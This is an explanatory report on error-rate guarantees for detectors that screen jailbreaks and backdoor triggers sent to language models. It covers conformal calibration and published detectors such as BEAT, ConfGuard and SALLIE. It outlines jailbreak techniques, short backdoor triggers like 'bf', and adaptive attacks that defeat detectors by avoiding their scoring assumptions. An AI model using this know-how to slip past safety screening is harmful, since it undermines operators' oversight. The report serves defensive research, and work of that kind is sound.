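# False acceptance rate guarantees for detectors of jailbreaks and backdoors in language models

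## Jailbreaks, backdoors, detectors and three error rates

A false acceptance rate guarantee is a proven upper limit on how much malicious input gets past a detector that screens what people send to a language model. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, and attackers look for inputs that defeat this training. One common defence is to put a detector in front of the model. Papers on the subject use the same terms for different kinds of detector mistakes, and a bound on one kind can be useless as a bound on another.

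NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the model's own user tries to get around restrictions on its outputs. In a simple jailbreak, the user makes a request that the model would refuse and tells it to start its reply with an agreeable word such as "Sure", hoping that it will then continue to agree. Other attackers translate the request into Zulu or append a string of characters found by an optimisation program. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors against twelve families of jailbreaks, including both of these methods.

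A backdoor gets into the model earlier, during training. The attacker adds training examples that pair a pattern, the trigger, with the behaviour the attacker wants, and the finished model acts normally until an input contains the trigger. The trigger can be as short as the letters "bf", one of the triggers Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test in *SAFER*, a method for limiting the malicious share of the inputs a detector accepts. A toxic-comment filter with that backdoor would pass an abusive comment as harmless whenever it contained "bf". The trigger can also be a grammatical pattern. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues) shows a film review whose opening changes from "Manages to be original" to "Will have been managing to be original".

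Jailbreaks and backdoors can overlap. NIST describes backdoor phrases that act as a universal jailbreak, making the model comply with any request. Both attacks pose the same problem for a detector, so this report uses "malicious input" to mean either a jailbreak prompt or an input that contains a backdoor trigger. Every other input counts as benign, even a plainly harmful request that uses neither attack, which the model itself has to refuse.

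### A score and a threshold

Nearly all the detectors in this literature have two parts, a scoring function that assigns the input a number and a threshold. Inputs that score below the threshold go on to the model, and the detector rejects the rest before the model answers. The inventive part is the scoring function. STRIP, an older backdoor detector, perturbs the input several times and checks whether the model's predictions change, on the theory that a trigger outweighs the rest of the text and keeps the prediction steady. Several jailbreak detectors compute the score from the model's internal activations. Papers differ on whether high or low scores are suspicious. Here a higher score always means a more suspicious input, and formulas from papers with the opposite convention have their signs reversed.

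A detector's scores for benign and malicious inputs overlap, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. Raising the threshold lets through more benign inputs but also more attacks.

A detector has two error rates, one for each kind of input. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of benign inputs that the detector rejects. Papers also call it the false positive rate or Type I error. Tehabsim and colleagues set it at 5% to compare with earlier work and at 1% as the stricter level for deployment. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of malicious inputs that the detector accepts, or one minus what most papers call the true positive rate. Xian and colleagues use "power" for the share of backdoored inputs that the detector catches, while Hu and colleagues use it for the share of benign inputs that the detector accepts. At a power of 99%, the detector accepts 1% of attacks in the first paper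 and rejects 1% of benign inputs in the second.

The term *false acceptance rate* (FAR) is even more ambiguous. In biometrics it is a miss rate, which NIST's *false accept rate (FAR)* entry defines as the proportion of wrongful identity claims that the system confirms. Hu and colleagues formally define FAR as the expected malicious share of the inputs a detector accepts. Their introduction uses the biometric sense, describing FAR as the proportion of backdoored inputs that a defence mistakes for clean ones, but their theorem bounds the malicious share of accepted inputs. From here on, FAR means that share, and miss rate means the biometric quantity.

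### From two error rates to the FAR

The malicious share of accepted inputs depends on something the detector does not control, namely how common attacks are. Let π be the malicious share of all incoming inputs, before any filtering. A random input is malicious and accepted with probability π*m*. It is benign and accepted with probability (1−π)(1−*r*). Those are the only two ways for an input to get in, so

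$$\mathrm{FAR} = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-r)}$$

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive at a detector with a miss rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 5%. If 20% of the inputs are malicious, 400 of the 2,000 attacks and 7,600 of the 8,000 benign inputs get through. The model receives 8,000 inputs, of which 400 are malicious, so the FAR is 5%. If attacks make up only 1% of traffic and the detector and threshold stay the same, 20 of the 100 attacks and 9,405 of the 9,900 benign inputs get through, and the FAR drops to 0.21%.

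| Malicious share | Rule | Attacks accepted | Benign inputs accepted | Miss rate | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Detector | 400 of 2,000 | 7,600 of 8,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 1% | Detector | 20 of 100 | 9,405 of 9,900 | 20% | 0.21% |
| 20% | Accept everything | 2,000 of 2,000 | 8,000 of 8,000 | 100% | 20% |
| 1% | Accept everything | 100 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 | 100% | 1% |

The detector is no better in the second row than in the first, since an attacker has the same one-in-five chance of getting past it. A larger malicious share raises the FAR. At 60%, which Hu and colleagues include in their tests, this detector's FAR would be 24%. Attackers decide how much to send, so they can influence the FAR of any detector with a fixed threshold.

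In the last row, the detector accepts everything, so *m* = 1, *r* = 0 and FAR = π. If attacks make up 1% of traffic, an operator with a FAR target of 5% can switch the detector off, let every attack pass, and still meet the target. A FAR target therefore constrains the detector only if the target is below the malicious share of traffic.

Solving the formula for the miss rate shows how much a given FAR asks:

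$$m = \frac{\mathrm{FAR}}{1-\mathrm{FAR}} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot (1-r)$$

With *r* at 5% and π at 20%, a FAR of at most 5% requires a miss rate of at most 20%. With π at 1%, the upper bound on the miss rate is 4.95, which rules nothing out because a miss rate cannot exceed 1. Keeping the miss rate to 20% would then require a FAR target of 0.21%, or about 0.02% if one input in a thousand were an attack.

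The same equation helps interpret published results. In the main comparison by Hu and colleagues, 20% of test inputs carry a trigger, so a detector that accepted everything would have a FAR of 20%. On BERT, an early language model, STRIP's FAR lies between 19.3% and 19.9% in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack. With Yelp reviews and a rare-word trigger, STRIP had a FAR of 19.5% and accepted 88.6% of benign inputs, which implies a miss rate of about 86%. It therefore rejected 11% of benign inputs and 14% of attacks. CUBE, which Hu and colleagues adapted from a method for cleaning training data, did worse in the same setting. It had a FAR of 32.2% and accepted barely half of the benign inputs, which implies that it accepted practically every attack. A FAR above the malicious share of inputs always means that the detector rejects a larger fraction of benign inputs than of malicious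 ones.

### A ratio in the population and a ratio in a batch

The formula describes an endless stream of traffic. In a finite batch, the malicious share of accepted inputs varies by chance. Hu and colleagues bound the average of this share over batches, counting it as zero when a batch has no accepted inputs. The same two quantities appear in multiple testing, where the false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the findings a procedure reports. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) distinguishes this rate, which averages a ratio, from the marginal false discovery rate, which divides one average by another. FAR is defined like the false discovery rate, but with inputs accepted as benign in place of reported findings.

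If the threshold is fixed and inputs arrive independently, the expected ratio equals the formula multiplied by the chance that the batch contains at least one accepted input. With the numbers of the first example, a batch of one input gives 0.05 × 0.80, or 4% instead of 5%. For ten inputs the difference is negligible, and it disappears entirely if batches with no accepted inputs are left out. *The positive false discovery rate* (Storey, 2003) shows essentially this, that when the data come from a mixture of two populations, the rate over the remaining batches is a posterior probability. SAFER does not fix its threshold but chooses it from the batch it is judging, so each decision depends on the other inputs, and the formula only approximates the expected ratio for large batches.

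The share of attacks among accepted inputs in a single batch can differ widely from the average over batches. If the long-run FAR is 5%, about a quarter of batches with 20 accepted inputs will have two or more attacks among those inputs, a share of at least 10%. Across 8,000 accepted inputs, the share would rarely differ from 5% by more than half a percentage point.

### Calibration data and kinds of guarantee

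These rates have to be estimated or bounded from data. A calibration set is a collection of examples whose scores are used to set the threshold. The examples must be held out from the detector's training, because a detector tends to give lower scores to benign inputs it was trained on, and a threshold based on those would be too low for new ones. Calibration sets in this field are often small. Xian and colleagues use 1,000 clean examples by default, and Tehabsim and colleagues use 200 prompts for one of their settings.

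The usual assumption linking calibration data to future inputs is exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines data as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same however they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though those are not independent. If a new benign input is exchangeable with *n* calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores, ties aside. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution and however good or bad the detector is.

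A conformal p-value expresses that rank as a fraction. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) count the calibration scores that are at least as extreme as the new one, add one, and divide by *n* + 1. If 19 of 999 benign calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A benign input gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, so rejecting every input with a p-value in that range keeps the false rejection rate at or below 5%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so 199 calibration prompts can never produce one under 0.005.

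Xiang and colleagues point out that the chance that an input is benign, given its p-value, also depends on two other things, which for a detector are the share of inputs that are malicious and how attacks score. A p-value of 0.02 therefore does not mean a 2% chance that the input is benign. In the example with attacks at 1% of traffic, the detector rejects 575 inputs, and 495 of them are benign, even though all 575 have p-values of 0.05 or less. For the same reason, Tehabsim and colleagues warn that a modest false positive rate can be a serious problem when most inputs are benign. The calibration set here contains no attacks, so the p-value does not bound the miss rate either.

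Guarantees also differ in what they average over. The 5% above is a marginal guarantee, which means it holds on average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. A team whose calibration set happens to contain unusually tame prompts will set its threshold too low and may reject 7% of benign inputs for as long as it keeps that threshold. Bates and colleagues consider a marginal guarantee too weak for someone who has one calibration set and many inputs to judge.

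A high-probability guarantee accounts for the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the error rate with that set stays below the target. The theorem of Xian and colleagues has this form, but it requires a more cautious threshold. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ at 5%, it covers only false rejection targets above about 4.3%, so a team that wanted 1% would need far more data or a sharper theorem.

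Both of those guarantees hold for a calibration set of stated size, whereas an asymptotic guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of samples grows. Hu and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the scores, SAFER's FAR is at most the target plus an excess that shrinks to zero as the calibration set and the batch grow. The excess contains unspecified constants, so the bound can't be calculated for, say, 1,000 calibration examples and a batch of 500. Hu and colleagues list behaviour at finite sample sizes as an open question.

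## Why detectors come without a bound on what they let through

Developers usually choose a detector's threshold in one of two ways. Some choose the threshold that best separates known attacks from benign inputs in a validation set. Others pick a false rejection rate, say 5%, and set the threshold at the score that 95% of benign validation inputs fall below. They then report the share of test attacks caught at that rate, or the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This curve plots the detection rate against the false rejection rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random malicious input scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. It is 50% for random scores and 100% for a detector that ranks every attack above every benign input.

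AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it is a poor guide to the miss rate at the threshold in use. Suppose 90% of attacks score above every benign input and the other 10% score below every benign input. The AUROC is a respectable 90%, but any threshold that accepts even one benign input also accepts at least a tenth of the attacks.

### Three detectors and their figures

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAT, a defence for chat models with a backdoor that switches off their refusals. BEAT puts a harmful request, the probe, in front of the user's input. The model normally refuses the probe whatever follows it, but tends to comply if the input contains the trigger. BEAT samples ten short openings of the model's reply to the probe alone and ten of its reply to the probe plus the input, then scores the input by the distance between the two sets.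 On two collections of 100 triggered prompts each, BEAT had an average AUROC of 99.6% and caught every attack at a false rejection rate of 5%.

Those figures are for triggers that were words, phrases or passages of text. When the trigger was a grammatical pattern, the AUROC fell to 93.7%. Yi and colleagues also tried BEAT on jailbreaks in which a program optimises a separate suffix for each request. The AUROC was still 91%, but BEAT caught only 55% of these attacks. With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores for 100 benign prompts, the false rejection rate on other benign prompts also varied, from 5% to 8%.

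*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's reply instead of the prompt. (Conf-Guard, with a hyphen, is a different system, for halting conversations.) The method relies on repetition in the poisoned training data. If an attacker puts the same target sentence in 10% of 10,000 training examples, three passes of training expose the model to that sentence 3,000 times and to each clean example three times. The model then produces every token (word or word fragment) of the target with near certainty. ConfGuard stops the reply after ten consecutive tokens that each had a probability above 99%. Average detection rates ranged from 94% to 99.8% across models and datasets, and average false rejection rates from 1.4% to 18.6%.

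Wang and colleagues studied both settings on their own attacks, and the best run length was about 14 tokens on two datasets and 9 on the third. Each attack aimed to produce a fixed target, such as a command that downloads and runs a program, and counted only if the reply contained the whole target. The backdoors BEAT looks for have no fixed target, because the model writes a different answer to each harmful request, so ConfGuard's detection rates may not carry over to them.

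*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) presents a detector of the same name for text and images. The detector uses the model's internal activations at the last token of the input. At each of several layers, it finds the most similar examples in a labelled collection of about 65,000 inputs and computes the share that are malicious. Its score is the average of these shares across the layers. The malicious examples include prompt injections, which try to override an application's instructions, as well as jailbreaks. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that missed the fewest validation attacks while rejecting at most 0.1% of benign validation inputs.

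On test data, SALLIE rejected 6% of benign texts when running on the model Gemma-3 and 11% of benign images on Phi-3.5, or 60 and 110 times the limit. Azov and colleagues state that the limit is a criterion for choosing a configuration and doesn't guarantee a rate in use. Miss rates also varied with the data. On Phi-3.5, SALLIE missed 3% of text attacks in validation, but 39% of text jailbreaks and 32% of text injections in the test. On Gemma-3, with the same threshold, it missed 1% of the visual injections from one benchmark and all 140 from another.

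### No bound holds for every attack

That jump from 1% to 100% is an instance of a general limit. Suppose a developer fixes a rule using benign data alone. Unless the rule rejects every input, an attacker might use only inputs that it accepts. The miss rate would then be 100%, and nothing in the benign data rules out this attacker. Any bound below 100% on the miss rate therefore fails for at least one distribution of attacks.

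More benign data makes the estimate of the false rejection rate more precise, but an attacker can still choose inputs from *A*. Randomising the decision helps little. A rule that rejects each input on a coin flip has a miss rate of 50% against any attacker, but it also rejects half of the benign inputs. In general, a rule with false rejection rate *r* cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 − *r*, because an attacker can send inputs that the rule accepts at least as often as it accepts the average benign one.

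Xian and colleagues likewise remark that no provable result on the power to detect backdoors is possible without some assumption about the distribution of backdoored inputs. The same limit appears in out-of-distribution detection, the wider problem of recognising inputs unlike the training data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better than random performance without assumptions about which other distributions matter. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) finds that guarantees also depend on the distributions involved when performance is measured by the area under the curve, which doesn't require a threshold.

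Real attackers are arguably limited in what they can send, since a jailbreak has to work and a trigger has to change what the model does, which may leave traces. Yi and colleagues found some evidence for this when they simulated an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its outputs close to those of a clean one. As the attacker put more weight on this, BEAT's AUROC fell from 99.7% to 80%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 60% to 15%. Another simulated attacker knew the probe and trained the model to refuse it even when the trigger was present, which brought the AUROC down to 42.6%, worse than random. Yi and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic, since a defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random.

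They may be right, but a proof that relies on this would have to state what attackers can and cannot do. Xian and colleagues do this for a simplified case, with normally distributed benign data, a linear classifier and a trigger that adds a fixed vector of known length. Only one trigger then fits a given backdoored classifier, so the defender can work out how attacks are distributed and derive the best detection rule. Language models satisfy none of these conditions exactly, and the detector that Xian and colleagues recommend in practice has a guarantee only on false rejections.

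### The worst-case FAR

If the miss rate can be 100%, the highest possible FAR follows from setting *m* = 1 in the formula for the FAR:

$$\mathrm{FAR}_{\max} = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-r)}$$

With a malicious share π of 20% and a false rejection rate *r* of 5%, attacks can make up as much as 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.76), or 20.8%, of accepted inputs. In this worst case, out of 10,000 inputs, all 2,000 attacks get through along with 7,600 of the 8,000 benign inputs. The detector does slightly worse than accepting everything because it removes only benign inputs. A stricter threshold that still catches no attacks removes even more benign inputs.

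| False rejection rate | Worst-case FAR, 1% malicious | Worst-case FAR, 20% malicious | Worst-case FAR, 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 20.2% | 60.2% |
| 5% | 1.05% | 20.8% | 61.2% |
| 50% | 1.98% | 33.3% | 75.0% |

This is the best FAR bound that a limit on false rejections can support, and it also requires an upper limit on the malicious share. The bound is never lower than the malicious share, so it can't show that the detector helps.

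Real detectors can reach the worst case. Hu and colleagues tested the detector of Xian and colleagues, which limits only false rejections, with 20% of inputs carrying a trigger. On news articles with a rare-word trigger and BERT as the model, one version accepted 95.2% of benign inputs and had a FAR of 20.8%, which is what the formula gives for a detector that accepts that share of benign inputs and catches no triggered ones. This version's FAR was above 20% in seven of the twelve combinations of dataset and attack on BERT, though it was only 3.7% in the best one. The score wasn't useless, since SAFER used it on the same articles and had a FAR of 7.9% while accepting 88.4% of benign inputs.

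### Which hypothesis to reject

In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard method for controlling the false discovery rate. Whether it also controls the false acceptance rate depends on the null hypothesis, the default assumption that the method must reject to report a discovery.

Bates and colleagues take "this input is benign" as the null hypothesis, so a discovery is an input flagged as an outlier, and a false discovery is a benign input that was flagged. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the same convention. Controlling the proportion of false discoveries makes sense for a bank that has to investigate every flagged transaction, because it limits the share of investigations that are wasted. It doesn't limit how many attacks go unflagged. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and a detector flags ten of those attacks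 and nothing else. It makes no false discoveries, yet 1,990 of the 9,990 inputs it accepts are malicious, a FAR of 19.9%.

To bound the FAR, the null hypothesis has to be "this input is malicious", so that a discovery is an input accepted as benign. The p-value must then rank the new score *s* among the scores of *n* known attacks:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration attacks with scores} \le s\}}{n+1}$$

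If 9 of 999 calibration attacks score as low as the new input or lower, its p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The input looks less suspicious than almost every known attack, which is evidence that it is benign. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the *N* p-values in a batch, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most α*k*/*N*, and accepts the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this works for conformal p-values, and their proof still holds when the roles of benign inputs and attacks are swapped. If the attacks in the batch and the calibration attacks are independent draws from one distribution, the FAR is at most α.

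Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, develop a related method for choosing promising candidates from a large pool. They suggest a use similar to attack detection, in which a hospital that sets aside low-risk patients without a human check may want to limit the share of high-risk patients among them. Their guarantee also requires labelled past cases that are exchangeable with the new ones. They also show that a method can be accurate on average but mostly wrong about the cases it selects. In a dataset where 3% of molecules were active against an HIV target, prediction sets that were right 90% of the time overall were wrong about roughly 80% of the molecules they selected as active.

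Benign calibration data isn't enough to compute this p-value. For backdoors, Hu and colleagues rule out the standard methods because a defender can rarely anticipate the type of attack and so can't collect representative examples. The shortage is less severe for jailbreaks. SALLIE's labelled collection has about 20,000 malicious inputs, many from public benchmarks. But on Gemma-3, SALLIE missed all 140 injections from a source outside that collection, so a large set of attacks isn't necessarily representative.

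### What a bound needs

A useful bound on the miss rate or the FAR requires something besides benign data, such as a set of attack examples. SALLIE missed none of 646 visual attacks on Phi-3.5, and from this Azov and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence limit of 0.57% on the miss rate. The same calculation gives 3.6% for a detector that misses none of 100 attacks, the size of BEAT's test sets. A limit below 1% requires at least 368 attacks without a miss. These limits apply to future attacks only if those attacks come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

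A defender without attack examples can make a separation assumption instead. Hu and colleagues assume that attacks never score in the range of the most ordinary benign inputs, such as the lowest tenth of benign scores. If so, every input in that range is benign, and counting them gives an estimate of how many benign inputs the batch contains. The malicious share, which SAFER needs to control the FAR, follows from that estimate. To support the assumption, Hu and colleagues cite earlier findings that backdoored inputs consistently score higher than clean ones. But benign data can't confirm where attacks score, and an attacker has a strong incentive to break the assumption.

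The remaining option is for the operator to have reviewers label a random sample of the inputs that the detector accepted. This measures the FAR directly for whatever attacks are arriving, and requires no assumption about scores. If the reviewers find no attacks among 1,000 accepted inputs, the 95% confidence limit on the FAR is 0.37%. However, the labels come too late to stop the attacks in the sample, and the limit covers only the period the sample came from. Reviewers also have to recognise the attacks, which is easy when a prompt ends in a string of random characters and much harder when the trigger is an unusual verb tense.

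## Setting a threshold from benign data to limit false rejections

A threshold set from benign data can limit how many benign inputs a detector rejects, whatever the attacks look like, but not how many attacks it accepts. The standard method is split conformal calibration, which sets the threshold using conformal p-values.

The bound on false rejections holds for any scoring function, so a developer can add it to a detector that was published without one. *IDEA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists six earlier detectors, including STRIP, whose published versions do not bound false rejections for a finite calibration set. In the paper's experiments, every competing detector uses a split-conformal threshold, so it has the same bound.

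### The procedure

1. Freeze the scoring function, including the model version and any prompt it uses.
2. Score *n* benign inputs that played no part in building the scoring function.
3. For each new input, with score *s*, compute the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{benign calibration scores} \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

4. Reject the input if *p* ≤ α, where α is the target for the false rejection rate.

With 999 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the detector rejects a new input if at most 49 calibration scores are at least as high as its own, because *p* is then at most 50/1,000. The detector can apply the same rule to live traffic without computing p-values, by rejecting every input that scores strictly above the *k*-th highest calibration score, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down, or 50 here.

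Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied this procedure to language models that screen email for phishing and spam. They advise collecting and scoring a fresh calibration set after any change to the scoring model, because new scores can't be meaningfully ranked against old ones. They also use the p-value to choose between responses. An analyst reviews emails with a p-value between 1% and 10%, and the system automatically blocks only those at 0.5% or less. The bound applies to each level of response, so at most 10% of legitimate emails trigger any response and the system blocks at most 0.5%.

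Only the threshold has to come from benign data. The scoring function can be trained on known attacks, and the same bound on false rejections is still available. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on six language models. A detector built only from safe inputs had an AUROC of 76% to 94%, compared with 97% to 99% for a simple classifier also trained on unsafe examples. They argue that such classifiers may do badly on attacks unlike those they were trained on.

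### Why the bound holds

Suppose the new input is benign and exchangeable with the *n* calibration inputs, and no two scores are equal. Sort all *n* + 1 scores from highest to lowest. The new score is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 positions. If it lands in position *j*, exactly *j* − 1 calibration scores are higher, so *p* = *j*/(*n* + 1). The detector rejects the input if *j* is at most α(*n* + 1), which is true of *k* positions. The probability of a false rejection is therefore

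$$\Pr(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The argument still holds when scores are tied. If ties were broken at random, all positions would again be equally likely. The formula for *p* instead counts each calibration score equal to the new one as higher. This can only raise *p* compared with random tie-breaking, so it can't cause extra rejections.

Tied scores make the detector more lenient than the target requires, sometimes by a lot. Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probability that an email was malicious, and it returned only ten distinct values across the collection. With 2,000 calibration emails and a 1% target, the detector rejected 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught 56% of malicious ones. A lower threshold would have caught 89% of malicious emails but rejected 1.5% of legitimate ones. A fine-tuned BERT model, with 1,176 distinct scores,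 caught 99.5% of malicious emails while rejecting 0.6% of legitimate ones.

One remedy is to settle ties with a random draw. This raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 80% and kept false rejections at about 1.1%, but 17% of the decisions depended on the draw. In a jailbreak detector, a fresh draw for each submission would let an attacker resend a borderline prompt until it passed. Averaging three GPT-4o answers per email avoids this problem if the detector stores the result. Averaging produced 105 distinct scores and a detection rate of 73%, with 0.5% of legitimate emails rejected.

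### From 99 calibration inputs to 18,445

The bound just proved is marginal. For a 1% target, the detector needs at least 99 calibration inputs to reject anything. With 98, the smallest possible p-value is 1/99, which is above 1%. With 99, the detector rejects any input that scores above the highest calibration score, and a benign input does so with probability exactly 1% if there are no ties.

Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the false rejection rate across random draws of the calibration set. For continuous scores, it is a Beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*. With 99 calibration inputs and a 1% target, the rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 3%. The spread relative to the target shrinks roughly with the square root of *n*α, so a 1% target needs five times as much data as a 5% target for the same relative precision. Even with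 1,600 calibration inputs, a 1% target has about a 3% chance of producing a rate above 1.5%.

To guard against an unlucky draw, a team can set the threshold at a higher calibration score. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives an exact calculation for choosing that score from the order statistics, which are the calibration scores sorted by size. In the simplest case, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the false rejection rate exceeds 1% only if no calibration input scored in the top 1% of the benign distribution. For *n* independent inputs, this has probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299.

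With more data the threshold can come down. If it is at the *j*-th highest calibration score, the false rejection rate exceeds α only if fewer than *j* calibration inputs fell in the top α of the benign distribution. The team therefore picks the largest *j* that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le j-1\big) \le \delta$$

where δ is the accepted risk of a bad calibration set. For a 1% target and δ at 5%, this gives the fifth-highest score out of 1,000, or the 84th-highest out of 10,000. The average false rejection rate is then 0.5% or 0.84%, so extra data brings the detector closer to its target. The calculation requires independent calibration inputs and not just exchangeable ones. Ties do no harm as long as the detector rejects only scores strictly above the threshold, since Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the Beta distribution remains a valid bound when scores tie.

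The rule of Xian and colleagues has a guarantee of the same form but adds a fixed margin to the quantile. It sets the threshold λ so that the share of calibration scores at or below λ is

$$\hat F(\lambda) = 1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This share can't exceed 1, so the theorem requires a target larger than the square root. A 1% target with δ at 5% requires at least 18,445 calibration inputs.

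| Target | Marginal bound | Order statistics, 95% confidence | Xian and colleagues, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 738 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 1.84 million |

Each method needs at least this many calibration inputs to give a guarantee for a threshold that can reject at least some inputs. The sizes in the last column grow a hundredfold when the target shrinks tenfold, because the formula divides by the square of the target. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gives a similar rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its expected value. Under this rule, the calibration set should be significantly larger than ln(1/δ)/(2α²), or about 15,000 inputs for a 1% target.

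The margin is this large because the proof uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. This inequality limits the largest gap between the distribution of the calibration scores and the true distribution, wherever that gap occurs, so the margin is the same at every percentile. With 1,000 inputs and δ at 5%, it is 4.3 percentage points. The standard error is 1.6 points at the median, where sampling error is greatest, but only 0.7 points at the 95th percentile.

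With a 5% target, 1,000 calibration inputs (the default of Xian and colleagues) and δ at 5%, the required share is 0.95 + 0.043, so the threshold is near the 99.3rd percentile, at the eighth-highest score. The next table compares the three thresholds. Its last column illustrates how many attacks each would miss if benign and malicious scores both followed normal distributions with the same spread, and the average attack scored two standard deviations higher than the average benign input.

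| Rule | Threshold | Average false rejection rate | Chance that the rate exceeds 5% | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 50th-highest score | 5.0% | 48% | 64% |
| Order statistics | 39th-highest score | 3.9% | 4.4% | 59% |
| Xian and colleagues | 8th-highest score | 0.8% | under one in a trillion | 34% |

Setting the threshold with order statistics achieves the 95% confidence but lowers the detection rate by five percentage points. The wider margin lowers it by another 25 points and provides more confidence than required.

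When the target is smaller than the margin, Xian and colleagues use the highest calibration score as the threshold. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, but order statistics still give a guarantee. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the false rejection rate at that threshold exceeds 1% with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

The one use of a uniform margin is to let a team adjust its threshold after looking at the calibration scores. The inequality covers every threshold at once, while the order-statistics calculation is valid only for a single target chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues provide a tighter way to do this. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ at 10%, their adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, while the uniform margin would raise it to about 0.04.

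### The detector of Xian and colleagues

Xian and colleagues pair their threshold with a score that measures how far an input lies from typical benign inputs inside the backdoored model. The defender can't see the training data but can read the model's internal representation of any input, φ(*x*). For BERT this is a list of 768 numbers. The score is

$$s(x) = (\varphi(x)-\mu)^\top M_\beta^{-1}\,(\varphi(x)-\mu), \qquad M_\beta = (1-\beta)\,S + \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

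where μ and *S* are the mean and covariance matrix of the benign validation inputs, tr(*S*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *S*, *d* is the number of dimensions and *I* is the identity matrix. With β at 0, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if benign inputs rarely vary in that direction. A larger β pulls the covariance matrix towards equal variance in every direction, which stabilises its inverse when data are scarce.

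They tested the score on ten image attacks and two text attacks. Its AUROC ranged from 92% to 100% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 71% to 99% on German traffic signs. STRIP's lowest AUROC was 39% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on the traffic signs. On short film reviews classified by BERT, the score beat STRIP against both text attacks, but against one of them it did worse than two other methods that use the same internal representation. On longer reviews, the score did best.

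Xian and colleagues also measured false rejection rates on both image collections, and the average over ten runs followed the target closely. This is weak evidence for the theorem because an average doesn't show how often a single calibration set leads to a rate above the target, and because the difference between 1% and 3% is barely visible on their plots, which run from 0 to 100%.

A more serious problem is that Xian and colleagues compute μ and *S* from the same benign inputs that set the threshold, so new inputs aren't exchangeable with the calibration inputs. With 1,000 inputs, 768 dimensions, normally distributed data and β at 0, the average score of a new benign input would be more than four times that of the inputs used for fitting. A threshold based on the fitted inputs would then reject practically everything. They knew about this problem and chose β to reduce it. They split the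 validation set, fitted the score on the larger part, and looked for a β at which a statistical test found no difference between the scores of the two parts. For text they chose 0.7. But the theorem assumes there is no difference, and failing to detect one doesn't prove that.

It is cleaner to fit the score on one half of the data and set the threshold on the other. With 500 calibration inputs, however, the margin rises to 6.1 points, so the theorem can no longer guarantee a false rejection rate of at most 5%. Order statistics still can, if the threshold is set at the 17th-highest calibration score, which gives an average false rejection rate of 3.4%.

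### What the optimality result covers

For the simplified case described earlier, with normally distributed benign data and a linear classifier, Xian and colleagues derive the score that catches the most attacks at any given false rejection rate. Let benign inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ, and let the classifier assign an input *z* to the attacker's chosen class if θᵀ*z* is positive, where θ is the classifier's list of weights. The trigger adds a vector γ of known length *c*. The share of triggered inputs that end up in the chosen class is

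$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma^\top \theta}{\sqrt{\theta^\top \Sigma\,\theta}}\right)$$

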